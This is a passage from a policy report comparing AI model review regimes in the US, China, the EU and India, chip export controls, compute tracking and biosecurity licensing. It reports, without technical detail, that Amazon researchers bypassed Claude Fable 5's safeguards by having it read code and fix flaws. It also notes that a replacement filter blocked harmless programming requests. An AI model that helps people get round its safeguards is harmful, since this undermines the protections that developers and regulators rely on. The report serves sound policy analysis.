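No government requires everything in Heron's review. China comes closest, because a company there must satisfy officials before offering a chatbot to the public, but the officials look mainly at the chatbot's answers on politics and other sensitive subjects. American officials have focused more on dangerous abilities, first through voluntary tests and then, in June 2026, with an order that took a model off the market. The European Union lets companies release general-purpose models without permission but can restrict the models afterwards.

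### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the American government. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models, according to the law firm Taft's briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

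A participating company gives early access to a model to CAISI's evaluators, who test it for abilities that matter to national security. They share their findings with the company, which decides whether to release the model. This lets officials learn how to test frontier models before anyone has to rely on their conclusions, much like the gradual start that Carpenter and Ezell describe. But a company can ignore results it dislikes or decline to take part.

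The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, which covers only hacking ability. A developer whose model counts as a "covered frontier model" can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the public may have to wait longer. The White House wanted officials and developers to choose these partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities could use the model to strengthen their defences. The order gives defenders time to prepare, but it sets no standard that a model must meet and includes no procedure for cases where officials think a model is too dangerous to release. Taft reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's access period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft.

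Developers can decline to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the National Security Agency (NSA) can still assess it and label it "covered" without their agreement, and that officials may not share the assessment. The agency would presumably struggle to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. The NSA knows a lot about hacking but has less experience explaining its decisions to the companies they affect.

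Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian news report that relays Axios's reporting, adds that the White House would show its criteria only to developers and researchers who needed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a chance to learn what the government was worried about when they commented on a draft, but a new company would not have had that chance.

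### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

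Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a frantic 24 hours after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

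The government never published a full explanation. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick named the danger his legal powers covered without describing the evidence that Anthropic's models posed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

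Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence, which it understood to concern the narrow technique of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It believed that pulling models over such findings would stop almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted in principle that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

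Anthropic later tested whether the technique had given users anything new. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result from a model already on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Rasser noted in late July that outsiders still didn't know the technical details or whether a third party had checked Amazon's claims. Officials may also have worried that the technique would work on more dangerous requests, although Anthropic says nobody had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly.

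The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his public explanation that officials had evaluated the risk "now presented" by the models.

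The main change by then was a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts, but it also stopped more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones too, it is hard to see why the first version had to come off the market, unless other officials had evidence that CAISI lacked or wanted a stricter standard.

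Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. Access to the safeguards should make later reviews more useful, because the dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, not about what the underlying model could do.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another affected developer, evidently OpenAI, which agreed on 26 June to release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. By then, an Anthropic customer had sued the Commerce Department, arguing that export law gave the department no power to issue the June order.

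### An informal veto or a statutory one

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring AI to be approved the way drugs are, but concluded that the government's handling of these models was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A law passed by Congress would require officials to tie a refusal to a specified risk, publish their reasons, and give the company a chance to appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections and had to negotiate in private. Cato also fears that an administration could use any available legal tool to punish companies it disliked.

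The political background makes that fear reasonable. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, and the administration had a security report to act on. But without published reasons, nobody outside the government could tell whether security or politics motivated the order.

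Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing and lost access to its market anyway, so Cato goes too far when it claims the episode shows that companies will face retaliation if they don't submit to voluntary tests. Companies might reasonably conclude that cooperating offers little protection, which would be a worse problem for a voluntary system than the one Cato describes.

A statute wouldn't remove political pressure either. Cato itself says the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons. A statute would also make many harmless models wait, whereas the June order directly affected only two. Cato's strongest argument is that written reasons let a company challenge a mistaken refusal and help other developers avoid the same problem.

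Anthropic has proposed one way to make those reasons more precise. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for judging methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale considers how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. An agency could use a similar scale, but officials should set the threshold for government action, because companies have an interest in making it high.

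### What the Super Intelligence Force requires

The administration turned to self-regulation in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

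Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this group of senior officials, which coordinates federal policy and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). When the group was created, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the AI Responsibility Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

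Members of the administration's task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for some of the promises. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these dates from a White House statement. The dates are commitments, so a company that misses one does not break the law.

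Even a company that keeps every promise won't need permission to release a model. Its auditor judges whether the company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe enough to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and each would have a reason to hire an undemanding auditor.

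The Force may yet recommend something stricter. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said in October that officials were not "just going to sit around" and trust companies' reports, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and evaluating companies' compliance measures. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates law enforcement and does not review models before release.

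### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Research and purely internal use are exempt, so China requires no review before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

The company first tests its own model. A technical standard issued in February 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination, and the theft of trade secrets. The company puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It then sends its results and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there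 check the application and try the model themselves, then pass the application to the national office for a final decision. A company whose service is built on a model that has already been through this process can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

The standard also tests whether a model refuses too often. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about Chinese history and politics. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. A danger agency could similarly measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work, such as the ordinary programming that Fable 5's new filter interrupted.

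The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, and more than 600 by November 2025. It publishes the names of services that complete the process but not of those that fail, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt without being given a clear explanation. The company asked other companies for advice, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, after several months. This suggests that a refusal may often mean a delay and another attempt, though one case can't show how the system usually works.

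An agency can learn more from this system about procedure than about preventing catastrophes. The tests concentrate on forbidden or harmful content, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass. The filing duty applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it does not clearly cover a developer that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download.

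### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. A system that sorts job applicants or marks exams, for example, needs a conformity assessment before sale. The maker carries out this assessment for most high-risk uses, but some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an accredited outside body to do it. The EU has postponed these requirements, so there is little experience with them yet.

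Developers of general-purpose models don't need permission to release them in the EU. A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

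The law also requires the Commission to state the exact grounds for a restriction and explain how the developer can challenge it. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a restriction, but it can skip this step in an emergency. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria for selecting models with the classified test used in the United States.

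The European approach avoids delaying every model, but it relies on the Commission discovering a problem in time. For an open-weight model, that means before the developer publishes it.

### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly went further than the EU. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The ministry gave them 15 days to report what they had done. The advisory followed a public row over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

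The ministry had no tests to apply and had not defined an unreliable model. A developer seemed to need permission if it described its model as experimental, but could claim not to need it by overstating the model's reliability. Founders and investors objected, and a minister said that the rule was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking companies to label unreliable models instead.

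### Speed, predictability and refusal

| Regime | What triggers review | Who tests | What officials can stop | Time | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The company volunteers | CAISI | Nothing | No fixed limit | Findings go to the company |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | The company volunteers a model that is good at hacking | Federal agencies | Nothing | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Criteria are not public |
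| US letter of 12 June 2026 | Another company's report | No published test | Use by foreign nationals | Immediate effect, lifted after 18 days | A general risk, without evidence |
| White House accord | The company signs | An auditor the company hires | Nothing | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Auditor reports to the board |
| China | Launch of a public service | The company, then officials | The launch | Several months in one reported case | No published refusals |
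| EU, high-risk uses | A use listed in the law | Usually the maker | Sale of a system that breaks the rules | No official wait for most uses | Officials must explain a restriction |
| EU, general-purpose models | Compute or designation | The developer, with possible checks by the Commission | Sale in the EU | No wait before release | The Commission must state its grounds |
| India, March 2024 | An "unreliable" model | Nobody specified | Release in India | No deadline for a decision | No duty to explain |

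The Commerce Department acted fastest, about a day after the Treasury Secretary reportedly heard from Amazon. An agency may need to move that quickly when attackers are already using a model. But reversing the decision took more than two weeks. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order that would lapse unless officials produced a written decision within 30 days. On that timetable, Fable 5 could have stayed off the market longer than it did. His plan would help mainly by letting officials choose a milder response, such as requiring a patch and closer monitoring when a bypass is narrow.

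A published standard makes review more predictable because a Chinese developer can run the required tests before it applies. The Hangzhou company's experience suggests that a standard isn't enough if officials won't explain a failure. American developers could predict less in June because no one had told them that export controls could apply to a model the government had already tested.

None of these governments is publicly known to have permanently refused a frontier model because of its dangerous abilities. In the American cases, officials got a stricter filter from Anthropic and a slower release from OpenAI. An approval agency would probably also spend much of its time negotiating conditions, so the law should specify which conditions it can impose and when a company can ask to have them lifted. The agency should also expect to revisit its approvals. Fable 5 was tested for thousands of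 hours, but only three days after its release the government acted on a bypass that someone else had found.

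## Licensing chips and data centres

A developer could escape every review described so far by training a model without telling the agency. It could easily hide the code, but training would take too many computers to hide easily. Suppose Heron's developer used Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and ran each one at 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the developer would need about 160,000 of them to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With servers and cooling, they would draw more than 200 megawatts. Even with newer chips, the developer would need tens of thousands.

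Few companies make such chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could start with the makers' sales records and trace the chips to their owners.

### Licensing the sale of a chip

The US government licenses exports of advanced chips, but an American company can buy as many as it likes at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains the calculation:

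TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, can do about 990 trillion of these steps a second with 8-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does 1,979 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same.

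The main limit for data-centre chips is 4,800, which equals 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TechPowerUp. The H200's performance is more than three times that limit.

BIS set this limit after its first attempt failed. Its October 2022 rule covered only chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and another legal Nvidia chip, the H20.

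In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion for restricting chips. It kept the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without a density limit, a buyer could combine many small chips into a machine as powerful as one built from restricted chips.

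Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The rule's second tier, which covers slower chips, starts at 2,400 for chips as dense as the H20, so the H20 came in 1.3% under the line. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both speed and density. TechPowerUp reported that AMD's cut-down MI309 was still too fast to get a licence.

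All of this was within the rules, since companies can see from a published limit what they may sell. But TPP measures only part of what makes a chip useful, and leaves out how quickly the chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. An agency could publish a numerical limit and keep the power to designate a particular chip that falls just below it, as the European Commission can with AI models.

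### What China may buy

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January put this into effect by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, as an example, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products.

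An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the sale. This is a stronger safeguard than letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay American orders, and for each type of chip, it may send China at most half the number it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

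*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records released by a House committee chairman, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. If all of them matched the H200, they could train five models of Heron's size at once. Tencent could buy 150,000 of these chips and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No deliveries had taken place by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

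Congress may soon take away some of this discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. As introduced, the bill also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Blocking one would take a joint resolution, which the president could veto, so Congress would delay licences more often than it blocked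 them. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply the controls to those countries' companies.

### Tracking chips after the sale

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require a location tracker or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that its foreign "neocloud" customers, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, must adopt software that can report a processor's location for government audits.

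One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply, since no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip's code must also stay secret, or another device could answer in its place.

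Belfield proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner, with random audits to check the records. The closest American equivalent is a monthly report that BIS introduced in November 2026. It covers sales in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Most exporters now need a licence to sell there, but sales to American-owned buyers are exempt if someone reports the chip's model, TPP, quantity, destination and owner each month, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The report would be a good basis for a register if it covered every large buyer, including those in the United States.

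### Checking who rents the chips

A chip can stay in its registered building while a customer on another continent uses it. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips rented them in South-East Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or owned by a parent based there. The *BIS Buys a New Toaster* briefing converts the limit into numbers of chips:

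| Chip | TPP | Licence policy for sales to China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumed refusal | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Presumed refusal | 223 |

The limit is low compared with what frontier training requires. At the efficiency assumed for Heron, 758 H200s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the European Union's compute threshold. Training Heron on them would take more than 50 years, but they could finish a 10²⁴-FLOP distillation run in about 39 days.

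To show that it didn't know of any forbidden use, a chip seller must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew. This gives sellers a reason to question data centres closely, and leaves the checking to the companies that have the information. A data centre that later starts serving such a customer needs its own permission, and those already doing so had 90 days to get a licence.

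The rule does not cover chips in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent them from an American data centre without one of these licences. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use that poses a serious risk to national security. An agency concerned with dangerous models would need to check large customers of every nationality, because an American start-up could also train one in secret.

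Customers can also split their work among several providers. The new rule counts data centres that share a computing job together, but a provider renting out 500 chips may not know that the customer has another 500 elsewhere. Only an agency that received reports from all the providers could calculate the customer's total.

### Licensing the data centre

The United States briefly had a scheme for approving data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for trusted status, to make chip deliveries quicker and more reliable. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided this into two programmes. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one would have let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres in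 most of the world under a single authorisation, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The other would have let companies build in specified places up to a specified size.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule abolished it along with the data-centre scheme. Exporters now need permission for many shipments to data centres, but no American authority approves the data centre itself. The earlier approach had advantages for an agency, because one thorough inspection could replace dozens of applications, and a company that broke its conditions would lose access to new chips, though it would keep the chips it already had.

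A domestic licence would be even more useful, since Heron's developer would most likely train it in the United States. At the efficiency assumed above, about 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. A licence for sites with at least that much computing power would cover any single site able to reach the American threshold within a year, and would exempt nearly every university. The operator would report large jobs and refuse to start any training run that lacked the agency's required approval.

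Inspectors would also need a way to check those reports. Belfield describes sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so customers' data stays private. Because a busy chip could be doing ordinary work, a missed deadline would justify further questions but not a penalty.

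Belfield would also make the right to accumulate advanced chips depend on obeying the rules for AI models. An agency with that power could punish a developer that hadn't yet released anything, which it couldn't do by threatening to keep the developer's model off the market.

### Evidence of diversion

Chip controls have had serious failures. According to IFP, Huawei violated American rules by using shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made them, faced a possible fine of $1 billion. Manufacturers still have to find out who their customers are, even if there are few enough manufacturers for regulators to watch easily.

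The number of finished chips smuggled into China is much harder to estimate. Trade records show what a company bought but not where the chips went afterwards. Rising imports into South-East Asia are also ambiguous, because Chinese companies could rent chips there without moving them to China. An estimate based on imports alone would count some of those rented chips as smuggled.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how difficult chip licensing is. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, and rented much of it to Alibaba. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by the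 time of NextShark's report. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. No court has found this to be true. The report also described her close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board.

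On the day he returned, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The listing is based on risk and is not a finding that anyone smuggled chips. One of the seven is a unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

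The listing may have been right, but it was slow, coming 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect, because Commerce had left out a designation that would extend it to foreign-made products, and most Nvidia processors are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would need a licence under that rule, and the listing means officials will refuse it by default. On this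 reading, the listing matters for the most advanced chips, though the omission could leave slower ones available.

These were the first additions to the blacklist since October 2025. In June 2026, the administration decided against adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, while trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. The number of blacklisted companies is therefore a poor measure of how much diversion takes place.

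### What hardware records would reveal

Good records would make it hard to hide a training run on Heron's scale. An agency could compare chip sales, reported locations, electricity use and declared customers. If a site with 20,000 chips drew full power for three months but reported hardly any customers, inspectors would have reason to visit. Malaysia is moving towards collecting such records. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

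A developer could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites connected by the internet, which is called distributed training. With 750 H100s at each site, Heron would need more than 200 sites. Coordinating them would be slow and difficult with today's methods, but better methods would make it easier. Regulators would miss such a run if they assessed each building separately. A register of chip owners would give them a better chance of finding it, because somebody would still have to buy the chips.

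Hardware records are much worse at detecting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. He cites an analysis of the improved methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The total computation was about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could finish in under four days at the efficiency assumed for Heron. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

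The half that needed more computing may matter more. Many ideas work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at scale. Scher cites other work showing that the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale. A secret group with one server might have plenty of good ideas but be unable to tell which would improve a frontier model.

An approval agency doesn't need to ban research, so it could tolerate more of this uncertainty than Scher's treaty could. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so the agency would have to keep lowering its hardware thresholds and would eventually be trying to track ordinary equipment.

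Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, many of which rely on people instead of chips. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, offering 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to place full-time inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators have done at American power plants since 1978. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, which makes this feasible. It would be less feasible if AI systems took over most of the research, because copies of a model are harder to find than people. Some of his other ideas, such as lie detectors and monitoring software on employees' computers, would be hard to justify for an agency whose purpose is to approve products.

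### Foreign developers and published models

A register of American chips can't stop a foreign developer from training a model on other hardware and publishing its weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. If the agency refused to let the developer publish Heron's weights, anyone might be able to download a model of similar ability about four months later. The refusal would still give banks, hospitals and software companies that time to prepare. Some dangerous skills might also take much longer than general ability to appear in a published model.

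Chip controls could lengthen the delay by making large training runs more expensive abroad. DeepSeek's success with chips that Nvidia sold legally suggests that the early limits were too loose to do this well. Tighter limits might work better, but they would give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, which American officials could neither license nor track.

Allied governments could close part of the gap through mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' approvals. A developer would apply once, and a model refused in one country could not simply launch in another. The Diffusion Rule came closest to this for hardware. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the rule let buyers in 18 allied countries import unlimited numbers of chips, partly because those countries had measures to prevent diversion. Most other countries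 would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. However, the rule recognised the allies as safe destinations for chips and did not address whether they reviewed AI models.

Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's system for regulating frontier AI. Countries without a certified system could not import the best chips, which would give governments a reason to join as long as they couldn't buy comparable chips elsewhere. The scheme would also need common tests, because developers would otherwise apply for approval in whichever country was most lenient. Neither the United States nor the European Union currently issues approvals for general-purpose models that the other could recognise.

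## Reviewing biological research

American biologists already work under rules closer to those the proposed agency would impose than AI developers or chip buyers do. A laboratory must get federal permission before holding certain pathogens, whoever funds the work. Oversight of other risky research depends mainly on who funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety (preventing accidental infections and leaks) or biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse), and that federal policy does not cover most privately funded research.

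### Permission to hold a pathogen

Suppose a private university wants to develop a better vaccine against plague. The plague bacterium is a select agent, so the university must register under the Federal Select Agent Program before it may hold a sample. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with a branch of the agriculture department that handles threats to crops and livestock.

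The university appoints a compliance official and writes plans for preventing theft, preventing infections among staff, and responding to emergencies. The FBI checks the backgrounds of that official and of everyone who will work with the plague bacterium. Inspectors then examine the building and its records and interview the staff. If they approve the registration, the university may hold the bacterium but must apply again to add another agent. Because the government can refuse the registration, it is a licence despite its name. Inspectors return for a renewal every three years and at least once in between, often without warning. After a serious violation, the government can suspend or revoke the registration, in which case the university must stop using the bacterium at once.

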